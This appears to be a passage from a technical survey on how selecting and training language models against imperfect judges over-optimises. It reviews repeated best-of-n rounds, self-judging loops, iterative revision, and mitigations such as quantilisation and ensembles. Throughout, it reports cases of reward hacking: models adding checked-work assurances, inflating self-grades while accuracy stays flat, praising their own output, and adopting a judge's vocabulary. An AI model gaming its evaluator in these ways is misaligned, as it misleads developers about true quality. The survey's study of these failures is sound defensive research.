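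That judge had a reference solution and a marking scheme, which a developer doesn't have for an unsolved problem. In a separate test of single gradings, removing both increased the average error of OpenAI's o3 from 1.0 to 1.7 points, but its rank correlation with the experts' marks fell only from 0.50 to 0.44. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so selection may worsen less than the average error does.

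In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), o4-mini judged its own proofs, eight for each problem. Selecting proofs through a tournament of pairwise comparisons raised accuracy by 17%, so any errors the model missed both when writing and when judging did not cancel the benefit. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), averaging more gradings of each proof improved selection until the benefit levelled off at 32 gradings, probably because the remaining mistakes were ones the judge repeats. The tests with 8 and 16 proofs are too small to rule out a decline with more proofs.

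*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of research agents' long attempts are less reliable when picking the one sound attempt from a group than when comparing it with a single flawed one. The drop was largest when the judge had to follow the agents' reasoning and use of tools. Part of any such drop is expected because the judge has more flawed attempts to reject. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that is right on 90% of pairs would prefer the sound attempt to all of seven flawed ones only 48% of the time. The result shows that choosing from a group is hard, not that adding attempts makes the chosen one worse.

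*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) claims that having a judge choose among four answers was worse than taking the first sample. The test used 30 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document. The judge's choices were right on three questions and the first sample on four, so the claim depends on a difference of one question.

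## Selection repeated over several rounds of training

A developer can train a model on answers chosen by a judge, then repeat the procedure on the trained model. In each round, the developer draws samples from the latest model, selects some by proxy score, and trains the model to write more answers like those. The effects of successive rounds multiply, so the overall selection can be strong even with only four or sixteen samples per prompt.

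### How the rounds multiply

Suppose that training copies the selected distribution exactly, so that the new model writes each answer as often as selection returned it, and that the judge stays the same. Let u still be an answer's score quantile among the original base model's samples. After one round of best-of-n, a sample from the new model falls below u with probability u^n. In the second round, the winner of n such samples falls below u only if all n do, which has probability (u^n)^n, or u^(n²). After k rounds the probability is

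u^(n^k),

which is the formula for a single round of best-of-n^k. In the same way, k filters that each keep the top fraction q of a prompt's samples leave the top q^k of the original ranking.

Four rounds of best-of-16 therefore match one round of best-of-65,536, though a developer who keeps one winner per prompt in each round draws only 64 samples per prompt. The KL divergence from the original model is about 10.1 nats, roughly the distance at which the true value of summaries from OpenAI's models began to fall under reinforcement learning.

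*BOND* (2024) tested this kind of compounding. A model repeatedly learned to imitate best-of-2 or best-of-4 selection from a recent copy of itself. Its average score from the judge kept rising, whereas the scores of models that imitated one round of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 levelled off. At equal KL divergence, the two approaches had essentially the same score, as the derivation predicts. This confirms that selection builds up over rounds, but because the scores came from the judge, we can't tell from them whether the answers improved.

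The effects of selection compound over rounds only if the judge can still distinguish between the new model's answers. If a filter uses the same numerical cut-off every round, a model that exactly learns the distribution of accepted answers will produce only answers that pass, so later rounds change nothing. The same is true of a judge that only accepts or rejects.

Repeated selection can do damage quickly. In the earlier example of rare faults, 10% of the base model's answers are good and 0.1% are worthless but receive the top score. One round at n = 44, the budget at which true value peaks, gives a true value of 0.95 but raises the share of these worthless answers to 4.3%. A second round at n = 44 is equivalent to best-of-1,936 and reduces true value to 0.14.

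Using a small n only delays this. With best-of-2, the mildest selection possible, true value peaks after six rounds.

| Rounds of best-of-2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent n | 2 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| True value | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The damage is also harder to undo than after a single selection. A developer who finds a fault in a best-of-n judge can replace the judge and sample again from the same base model. But after three rounds of training at n = 44, the model would write a good answer only about once in 10^37 attempts, so even a perfect judge would almost never have one to select.

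### What training changes

Real training copies the winning samples imperfectly, because the model learns what a limited number of them have in common and applies it to other prompts. Suppose the judge slightly favours answers that end with an assurance that the working has been checked. The winners for a few hundred prompts will contain this assurance more often than the other samples do. The trained model may then add it to its answers on thousands of prompts where the base model almost never would have.

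The factor-n limit applies only to selection from a fixed model, so it doesn't cover selection repeated over several rounds of training. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so training rarely creates behaviour that was impossible before. But training can make a behaviour common even if no practical number of samples would have uncovered it beforehand.

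Generalisation is also the main reason to train in rounds. A model that learns a method from its successes on some problems may solve others that it had always failed. If it only reproduced the selected answers, it could never produce a good answer that the base model hadn't already written.

According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), self-training can make a model worse through the dynamics of optimisation alone, even when the reward model isn't misaligned. A decline over several rounds therefore doesn't prove that the judge caused it. To separate the two causes, an experimenter can run the same loop with true labels in place of the judge.

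Some developers restart training from the original model in each round. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which filters samples with a right-or-wrong reward, does this to limit drift and over-fitting. Restarting prevents small side effects of training from building up in the weights, but it doesn't undo the selection, because the training examples still come from the latest model. If the restarted model imitates those examples exactly, k rounds of best-of-n are still equivalent to choosing the best of n^k samples from the original model.

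### Rising cut-offs with a fixed judge

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, repeatedly trained machine translation models on their own filtered outputs. In the German-to-English task, the model wrote 100 translations of each sentence, and a learned judge called Metric X scored them without a human translation for comparison. The researchers trained the model on the translations that scored above a cut-off, then raised the cut-off and trained it again on the smaller set that remained. After several such steps, they drew a new batch of translations from the improved model. They also kept the original human translations in the training pool to stop the model from drifting too far.

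| Training | Average score from the judge |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One batch of samples, no filter | 71.9 |
| One batch, four filtering steps | 77.8 |
| Two batches, three filtering steps on each | 83.1 |

Human raters then compared the translations with those of the model trained only on human examples, scoring each from 0 to 6. They preferred every version of ReST to that model, so the loop improved true value. But they ranked the versions differently from the judge. The judge's scores kept rising with a second batch, while the raters' scores were highest with one, so adding the second was over-optimisation.

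Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the judge became less reliable as the model moved away from its starting point. Their data also show that, from the beginning, the judge's scores varied much more among translations that people rated 3 or lower than among better ones. This can eventually make selection favour the worst answers. The researchers attribute the spread to the judge's training data, which consisted mostly of good translations. They also found that repeating a sentence sometimes raised its score.

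After three filtering steps, the translations chosen by best-of-200 selection reached the top of the judge's scale and scored above the human reference translations. The judge can't distinguish between answers that all get the maximum score, so the model could not have learned much from further rounds. A developer could also mistake these scores for evidence of superhuman translation.

ReST's filtering loop seems to have done less damage than reinforcement learning. With a similar amount of data, BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points in a reinforcement learning run but did not change under ReST.

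### Retraining the judge between rounds

Gulcehre and colleagues proposed, but did not test, retraining the judge on new human labels between batches. These labels would help because selection makes the judge's errors common enough to notice. In the example with 0.1% worthless answers, 10,000 comparisons between pairs of the base model's answers would include about 20 worthless answers. After one round of best-of-44, 10,000 comparisons would include about 860. If people recognise these answers as worthless and the retrained judge ranks them last, a second round at n = 44 would return a good answer almost every time, compared with 14% of the time with the old judge.

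The retrained judge may still have faults that were too rare to show up in either set of comparisons. Suppose another kind of worthless answer makes up one in 100,000 of the base model's samples, and both judges rank it first. After the second round, it makes up about 2% of answers. A third set of labels could then correct the judge, but the model would already have learned to write such answers. Errors that the labellers make will remain after any number of rounds.

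Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of a retrained judge from their formula for reinforcement learning, in which the gold score is d(α − β log d) and d is the square root of the KL divergence. Split the distance d into k rounds of length d/k, with a new judge for each. One round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds add up to

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining adds β·d·log k compared with covering the same distance in one round. The derivation assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that distances add up from one round to the next. Retraining doesn't change the α term, so it doesn't correct any loss that α reflects, such as regressional error. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.

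The formula's assumptions must also fail as training continues. Under the formula, if every round stops at the single-round peak, k rounds gain k times as much as one, so the total gain grows without limit. In practice, later rounds should gain less because the model has fewer mistakes left to correct.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of retraining. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained 70-million-parameter judges on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train a 410-million-parameter model against the latest judge. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, the score stayed positive at such distances when the model was restarted each round. The gap between proxy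 and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best judge, partly because it had more data. By the fourth round, the pooled judge had four times as many comparisons as in the first. But judges trained only on the newest comparisons also avoided the collapse, so fresh comparisons helped even when the training set was no larger. Averaging the scores of old and new judges was no better than using the newest judge alone, except with larger judges of 160 million parameters, where averaging did almost as well as pooling.

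The starting model for each round also mattered. Wolf and colleagues had the best results when they returned to the original model each round and trained it against the new judge. Unlike in the restart in *Beyond Human Data*, the previous model's answers were used only to train the judge. The new model didn't imitate them, so selection did not build up over rounds. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest model, as Gao and colleagues' formula assumes, the model did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new weights helped on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most still did not recover.

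This isn't a fair test of the formula, which is most favourable when each round is short. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round, enough to push the first model well past its peak. The models were also very small by current standards. Still, we would expect this failure to recover if early rounds had removed most of the good answers from the model's outputs.

### When the model judges itself

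Human labels are expensive, so some developers let the model grade its own answers. Each round of training then changes both the judge and the generator but adds no outside information about which answers are good.

Suppose a model judges an answer by how likely it is to give that answer, and each problem has one right and one wrong answer. The model is right 60% of the time on 70% of the problems, and 40% of the time on the rest. With best-of-3, the less common answer wins only if all three samples agree on it. After one round, the model is right 93.6% of the time on the first group of problems and 6.4% on the second. Overall accuracy rises from 54% to 67%, and a few more rounds bring it to 70%. By then the model approves of practically all its own answers, and it almost never gives the right answer to the remaining 30% of problems. Self-judging raised accuracy by making the model more consistent,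 but this also entrenched its most common errors.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, reported an early success. They first trained Llama 2 70B on human-written examples and on examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. Training with DPO taught it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. In a related experiment, training on good answers alone did not help, so the loop does more than teach the model to imitate its best answers.

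After two rounds of self-judging, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its grading also agreed with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, which Yuan and colleagues rated themselves, the model's advantage over a baseline grew with each round.

These results are encouraging, but the average answer had more than doubled in length, and GPT-4 may have rewarded the extra length. Accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The grading test used human rankings of other people's answers, so it couldn't measure whether the model was overrating its own. The design limited the risk of over-optimisation because the model had learned to grade from examples that agreed with human rankings, each round selected from only four answers, and evaluations by a different model, Claude 2, determined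 when training stopped. Yuan and colleagues say they did not establish whether reward hacking could occur with more rounds.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, looked for over-optimisation in a setting with checkable answers. Qwen3-4B answered school arithmetic problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. In each of two rounds, the model gave four answers to each of 128 problems and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

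| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the judge accepts | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that are right | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 65% | 91% |

Accuracy barely changed, so this isn't over-optimisation as defined here. But the judge now accepted nearly all of the model's answers, right or wrong, so its verdicts had become almost useless for choosing among them. A developer with no answer key would have concluded that the model had improved greatly.

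As a control, Zhou repeated the training with true labels. The judge's pass rate did not inflate, which suggests that the judge caused the inflation in the main experiment. However, accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points with true labels. The set-up left little room for improvement, so the flat accuracy in the main experiment is weak evidence about whether self-judging can help. When Zhou allowed the model to reason, it answered 76% to 88% of the problems correctly before training, and its pass rate exceeded its accuracy by only 9 to 13 points after training. The gap was smaller partly because a pass rate can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers.

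Models that had played no part in the training also accepted a larger share of wrong answers after it. A Gemma judge accepted 92% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 76% before training, and a Llama judge accepted 57%, up from 48%. Training against three judges at once, where an answer counted only if all three accepted it, did not help. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The result varied by chance, however. When Zhou repeated the self-judging loop with a Gemma model in both roles, the pass rate inflated in three of five runs.

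### Repeated revision without training

Repeated revision using a judge's feedback can inflate the judge's scores without changing the model's weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had one model revise college application essays while a second copy of it graded them and suggested changes. They started with 23 human-written essays and ran five rounds of revision. Human annotators, three per essay, scored the essays on the same 1-to-10 scale without knowing which round each came from.

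With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the grader's marks rose well above the human marks, which fell in the last round. People saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the grader's marks were also too high, but human marks were rising by the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and grader share blind spots, and that revision leads to essays they both overrate. One of their results counts against this explanation. When they gave the essays to a new copy of GPT-3.5 without the earlier drafts and comments, its marks stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited a blind spot in the model, the new copy should have overrated them too. The conversation itself more probably distorted the marks, perhaps because it showed the grader that the author had followed its advice. In that case, using a fresh copy for each grading would remove much of the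 inflation.

An exploit in revised instructions can affect more outputs than one in a revised essay, because the system reuses the instructions on every later input. Wahi describes an automated process that rewrote the prompt of a system for identifying defects. One revision made the system adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge then passed 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%, but the defects the system reported were no more likely to be real.

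### Loops with some true answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reports the clearest rise in accuracy under self-judging. Its method uses continuous reinforcement learning instead of separate rounds. Qwen3-4B-Base answered school arithmetic problems, then used its current weights to estimate the probability of "yes" in reply to "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of this probability. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as in training with the true answers.

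This seems to contradict Zhou's result on the same kind of problem, but Rentschler and Roberts let the model write out its reasoning. The model could evidently learn to solve most of the problems, and its verdicts on its own attempts were accurate enough to reinforce the better ones.

When training continued far beyond this point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with repeated final answers and assurances that no other conclusion was logical. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Before the collapse, it made little difference whether the judge was the current model or a frozen copy of the original. Updating the judge is therefore unlikely to be the main problem here, since a frozen copy also has weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit.

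When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer on 10% of prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They suggest that these prompts anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The form of the reward probably helps too. Suppose that, after long training, the judge gives a right answer a 95% chance of being correct and a persuasive wrong one 99%. The wrong answer's reward is then higher by 0.04. If the judge has seen the solution and gives the right answer 99% and the wrong one 1%, the right answer's reward is higher by 4.6, so one prompt with a solution can outweigh about a hundred without.

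*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for a model that learns to simulate the environments in which software agents work. The model engaged in reward hacking by praising its own output, so its developers based part of the reward on a rule-based check of correctness, which the judge's biases can't influence.

Zhou found a way to select answers without knowing the true ones, on problems that the judge can solve. The judge worked out its own answer without seeing the model's, and accepted the model's answer only if the two matched. Over three training runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy did not rise. The conditions were unusually favourable, because the judge could solve 93% of the problems and only about 20% of the answers it checked were right. On problems that the judge can't solve, this check would reject most right answers, leaving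 the model few answers to train on.

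## Methods that reduce over-optimisation

The simplest way to avoid over-optimisation is to draw fewer samples. The judge's scores keep rising after true value has peaked, so a developer needs some true labels to choose how many to draw. These labels can come from people, from a check such as a unit test, or from a better judge that is too expensive for everyday use.

### Capping the number of samples

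Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune, which sets n from a pool of answers that have both proxy scores and true labels. It converts each proxy score into a score quantile u, then looks for the n at which a small increase would leave the average true value unchanged. For best-of-n, this is the n that solves

∫ Q(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

A standard root-finding method such as bisection solves the equation. But V(n) is also flat at the bottom of a trough, so for a curve that turns twice, like the earlier three-term example, the solution may be the wrong n. A developer with a labelled pool can avoid this by computing V(n) for every n up to the size of the pool and choosing the n with the highest V(n).

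Gui and colleagues used half of their prompts to set a cap on n and the other half to test it. For each of their 65 pairings of judge and task, they compared the judge's top four answers out of 32 with the average answer on the first half. If the top four were less often correct, they capped n at the value that gave the highest accuracy on those prompts. Otherwise they left n at 32. On the second half, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points in the six pairings where the judge's top answers were worse than average, and by 0.85 points over all 65. Those six pairings account for nearly all of the overall gain. In three of them, the judge had clearly lowered accuracy from the first extra sample, so much of the benefit came from no longer using a harmful judge.

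The test used about 8,000 labels to set each cap, from some 250 prompts with 32 answers each. Collecting that many labels costs little if a script can check the answers, but a lot if people have to check them. A single cap is also a compromise between prompts that peak at different values of n.

### Selecting less greedily

Soft best-of-n draws n samples but doesn't always return the top one. It picks at random, with probabilities that increase with the score:

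P(answer i is returned) ∝ e^(λ·Sᵢ).

In soft best-of-n, every sample is equally likely to be chosen at λ = 0, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tried it in their experiment with 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a judge they had made wrong only in a top band of its ranking. When that band was 5%, soft best-of-n at the best λ gave about 10% more true value than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

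In a more realistic test, they trained judges with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, in some runs with 25% label noise. The judges then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When best-of-n over-optimised, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak gold score and stayed there. The best λ was zero, which means ignoring the judge, when the judge's scores always conflicted with the gold model's.

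These results show that soft selection protects a developer who has drawn too many samples. They don't show that it beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n, and if the rule depends only on the ranks of the samples, it can't. Suppose each answer has 1 + c times the weight of the answer ranked just below it, with c positive. By the binomial theorem, the weight of the j-th answer from the bottom is

(1 + c)^(j−1) = Σ C(j−1, m−1)·c^(m−1), summed over m from 1 to n.

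For each m, C(j−1, m−1) is proportional to the chance that this answer wins when best-of-m picks from the same n samples. Soft selection by rank is therefore equivalent to choosing m at random and running best-of-m. Its expected true value is a weighted average of V(1) to V(n), so it can't exceed the highest of them. This would explain why soft selection by rank did no better than the cap in Gui and colleagues' tests, where it gained 9.16 points in the six failing pairings and the cap gained 9.24. A rule that uses the scores themselves also responds to the size of the winner's lead, so it may do better or worse.

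Best-of-Poisson, another proposal by Khalaf and colleagues, chooses the number of samples at random explicitly. The developer draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. The aim is to imitate the distribution with the highest average proxy score for a given KL divergence from the base model, which is also the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the scores are expressed as quantiles, best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more than the minimum to reach a given average score. (Redrawing whenever the Poisson number is zero, instead of adding one, would remove even this gap.)

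A developer can use best-of-Poisson to approximate what training with a KL penalty of any strength would produce, without training a model for each strength. But it protects against the judge's errors no better than a well-chosen fixed n does, because its expected true value is again an average of V(n) over different values of n.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Quantilisation can do better than best-of-n, even with the best choice of n. It draws N samples, keeps the top fraction by score, and returns one of those at random. The table applies it with a very large N to the earlier example, where 10% of answers are good and 0.1% are worthless but receive the top score.

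| Fraction kept | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10.1% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Best-of-n reaches only 0.95. It needs about 44 samples to make finding a good answer nearly certain, but drawing that many makes each worthless answer almost 44 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. Quantilisation at 10.1% makes no answer more than about 10 times as likely, however many samples the developer draws.

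With a smaller N, the best fraction is lower. If N is 100, a random choice from the top five gives 0.97, but one from the top eleven gives only 0.84, because the 100 samples often contain fewer than eleven good answers. Choosing the fraction well therefore requires a rough idea of how common good answers are. The rule returns bad answers if the fraction is too large, and the ones that the judge overrates if it is too small.

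Sriraman and Block arrive at this rule, without calling it quantilisation, by penalising selection that makes any answer more than M times as likely as under the base model. They set the penalty high enough that exceeding the limit never pays. The best policy is then to make every answer in the top 1/M of the ranking exactly M times as likely and to discard the rest. Up to constants, they prove that

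loss in win rate ≤ M·e + unreachable share + 1/N,

where e is the judge's pairwise error, as before, and the unreachable share is now calculated for the factor M. In their bound for best-of-n, the error term grows with the number of samples. Here it depends on M, and N appears only in a term that shrinks.

In the example with 0.1% worthless answers, M is 9.9 and e is 0.0011, so the error term is about 0.01. Sriraman and Block report no experiments. Because M also has to be tuned, they expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice unless a developer needs protection against a large N.

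### The pessimistic algorithm

Huang and colleagues instead limit selection with weights that depend on both the scores and the ranking. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a setting β controls how cautious the selection is.

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cut-off c at which max(0, (S − c)/β), averaged over the N answers, equals 1. The value of this expression for an answer is its weight, the number of times likelier selection should make it.
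3. Go through a set of samples one at a time. Accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by (1 − c)/β, the weight of a perfect score, and return the first one accepted.
4. If the rule accepts none of them, return one further sample without selection.

If five answers have scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and β is 0.2, the cut-off is 0.4. The top answer has a weight of 3, the next has 2, and the others have 0, so the rule's target probabilities are 60% for the top answer and 40% for the next. With β = 0.04, the rule always returns the top answer. With β = 1, the cut-off is below zero, and even the lowest-scoring answer has about a 10% chance of being returned.

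The weights maximise the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance from the base model that grows with the square of the weights. With a KL penalty, the weights would instead grow exponentially with the score, as in soft best-of-n. Sampling accurately from the KL version by accepting and rejecting answers may take around e^(1/β) samples, while the chi-squared version takes around 1/β, apart from a logarithmic factor. At β = 0.1, these formulas give about 22,000 samples for the KL version and 10 for the chi-squared version.

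For a large enough N, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constants,

loss ≤ √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β,

where C measures coverage and ε² is the judge's mean squared error. N doesn't appear in the bound. The best choice, β = ε/√C, makes all three terms equal to √(C·ε²), which matches the lower bound for any selection method. To make this choice, a developer needs to know both C and ε, and usually knows neither.

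In the example with 0.1% worthless answers, C is 10 and ε² is 0.001, so the best β is 0.01 and each term is 0.1. The algorithm does much better than this limit and reaches a true value of about 0.99. The judge gives good and worthless answers almost the same score, so the algorithm gives them almost the same weight. If the good answers scored only 0.5, the same β would give a true value of 0.94.

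The guarantee puts a lower bound on the true value, but the value can still fall. Huang and colleagues point out that if the algorithm starts out better than its bound, increasing N can make it worse, though not worse than the bound.

Their experiments modestly support the method. They compared the pessimistic algorithm with best-of-8,192 for four judges on three tasks, using Phi-3-Mini as the base model. The pessimistic algorithm was more accurate in eight of the twelve cases, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. It helped most clearly with the weakest judge on school arithmetic, where its accuracy ended 0.9% above the base model's, while that of best-of-8,192 ended 5.6% below.

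Huang and colleagues' comparison favoured the pessimistic algorithm because they used the best β for each case but fixed n at 8,192. Sriraman and Block, one of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, say that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly outperformed the pessimistic algorithm in practice, either in accuracy or in the number of samples required. Huang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the type of task, since their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is near-optimal when answers are simply right or wrong. They expect the pessimistic algorithm to have a larger advantage on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as proofs.

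### Adapting to the scores

How cautious a rule should be may differ from prompt to prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, set the degree of caution for each prompt from the highest scores among its samples. They first scale the scores to run from 0 to 1. They then take the top K samples, where K is about the square root of N, and calculate

κ = the average of log((1 − score of sample K+1) / (1 − score of sample i)) over those K samples.

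This is the Hill estimator, a standard way to measure the tail of a distribution. Here κ is large when many answers score close to the maximum. The method converts it into a number α between 1 and 2,

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

and returns a sample with probability proportional to (1 + (α − 1)·S/λ)^(1/(α−1)). As α approaches 1, this becomes soft best-of-n. At α = 2 the weights rise only linearly with the score, so selection is more cautious.

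Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 samples per prompt. They report that true value eventually fell under best-of-n and soft best-of-n, and levelled off early under the pessimistic rule. Best-of-Tails reached a higher true value than the pessimistic rule, without the later decline. They warn that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, when it uses seven scores or fewer, and that it can be wrong when the distribution of scores has several peaks.

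One reason to doubt the method is that it sets the level of trust in the judge without any evidence about the judge's errors. Two judges that gave a prompt's samples the same set of scores would get the same α, even if one ranked the answers in reverse. Hsu and colleagues derive their rule from a bound on the loss, but the bound assumes a given average error and doesn't specify where in the ranking the errors occur.

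The other problem is that the cautious end of Hsu and colleagues' range differs from Huang and colleagues' algorithm, although Hsu and colleagues treat the two as the same. It has linear weights but lacks the original's cut-off. With scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, it can't choose the top answer more than 42% of the time, however small λ is, whereas the original algorithm can choose it every time. Its choices also depend on where the judge's scale puts zero, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to all five scores lowers the 42% limit to 27%, but in the original algorithm the cut-off moves with the scores, so the choice stays the same. If Hsu and colleagues ran the pessimistic rule in this form, that may be why it levelled off so early.

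### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The rules so far limit how far selection moves the whole distribution of answers. A developer can instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unusual. Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed two ways to do this, which Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) summarise in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. One favours answers that are close to the base model's other samples. The other adds a term to the judge's score, the logarithm of the base model's probability of writing the answer. Longer answers have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so this term favours short answers unless the developer divides it by length.

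Yu and colleagues call their version caution. It measures how unfamiliar an answer is to the judge, using the activations (internal numbers) that the judge's early layers compute from the answer. The developer trains a small network to predict these activations on ordinary, unlabelled answers from the base model. The network should predict less accurately for answers unlike those it was trained on, so its error measures unfamiliarity. The selection rule subtracts λ times this error from the judge's score and returns the answer with the highest result. Computing the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the answer.

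The test of caution used three sets of problems, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and the small OASST reward model as the judge. The network was trained only on answers to school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), so the other two sets were outside its training data. The table shows accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
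| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Judge and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy by almost ten points at n = 512. The gain over best-of-n with a well-chosen n is smaller, since the judge alone peaked at 79.3% and the combination at 82.6%. On the other two sets, choosing the most familiar answer without the judge worked better than combining familiarity with the judge's score. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combination at n = 512 even scored below the judge's own peak of 17.3%. The penalty seems to have identified good answers on its own, perhaps because right answers resemble each other more than wrong ones do, which majority voting also assumes.

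In a further test on GSM8K, increasing the penalty's share of the combined score from 0.2 to 0.8 raised accuracy at n = 512 from 72.5% to 81.0%. With the share at 0.8, accuracy was only 74.9% when the network learned to predict random features instead of the judge's own.

Caution can penalise original solutions because they are unfamiliar, and it does little to prevent common mistakes. Suppose 30% of samples contain a mistake that the judge scores as correct, and the judge ranks these samples first. Caution would not penalise them much, because they are ordinary for the base model. Quantilisation at 10.1% would return only these samples, even though it makes them only about three times as likely. The developer has to change the judge to correct an error this common.

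### Combining several judges

An ensemble scores each answer with several judges and combines the scores, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?*, published the same year, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it.

An ensemble helps less when its members share more errors. Suppose that, for each of two judges, 0.1% of samples are worthless but get the top score, and the developer uses the lower of the two judges' scores. If the judges' errors are independent, only one sample in a million is worthless and gets the top score from both, and V(1,000) rises from 0.37 to 0.999. If the judges share half of their errors, V(1,000) rises only to 0.61.

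Wang and colleagues give a formula for ordinary errors, on the assumption that they are normally distributed. If m equally good judges have errors with a correlation of η between each pair, together they are worth

m / (1 + η·(m − 1))

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, sixteen judges are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number is worth more than two. If one judge ranks 69% of pairs correctly, sixteen independent judges would rank 98% correctly, but sixteen with correlated errors would manage only 75%.

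SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool) adds up the judges' weighted scores, including the base model's own log-probability as one of them. It adjusts the weights, which can be negative, to maximise true value on a small labelled set. In a test with multiple-choice science questions and an artificial judge, the best weight turned negative when the judge was right less often than random guessing, because its preferences then helped to identify wrong answers.

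For school arithmetic, Wang and colleagues used four small language models as judges. Each scored an answer by the average log-probability it gave the answer's tokens. The same models took turns as the base model. The researchers drew up to 200 samples per question and used 200 labelled questions to set the weights. The table shows accuracy averaged over n from 20 to 200. The best-of-n column uses whichever judge, or simple sum of judges, did best.

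| Base model | One sample | Best-of-n | SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

SLOP gained up to 3.4 points over a strong baseline when the base model was weak, but gained nothing when the base model was the strongest of the four. With the two weakest base models, SLOP learned to put most of the weight on Phi-3.5-mini, so much of the benefit probably came from having a better model judge a worse one's answers. A developer with access to all four models would do better to use Phi-3.5-mini directly, because its first answer was right more often than the best selection from any of the other three.

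### Training and testing the judge

More comparisons also improve a judge, but Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit grows very slowly with their number. Choosing the comparisons well helps. In the example with 0.1% worthless answers, a developer who labels random samples will find one worthless answer per thousand labels. If the developer instead labels the winners of best-of-1,000 selection, 63% of them will be worthless, so ten winners will include about as many worthless answers as 6,300 random samples. However, the developer must generate and score 1,000 samples to get each winner.

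In a simple form of adversarial training, the developer searches for answers that the judge overrates, corrects their labels and retrains the judge. The developer can also search with a model trained to fool the judge, which may find faults too rare for sampling to reveal. Either way, retraining corrects only the faults that the search finds, and the retrained judge will rank different answers at the top. Yu and colleagues argue that a developer can collect representative good answers fairly easily but can't list every way of exploiting a judge.

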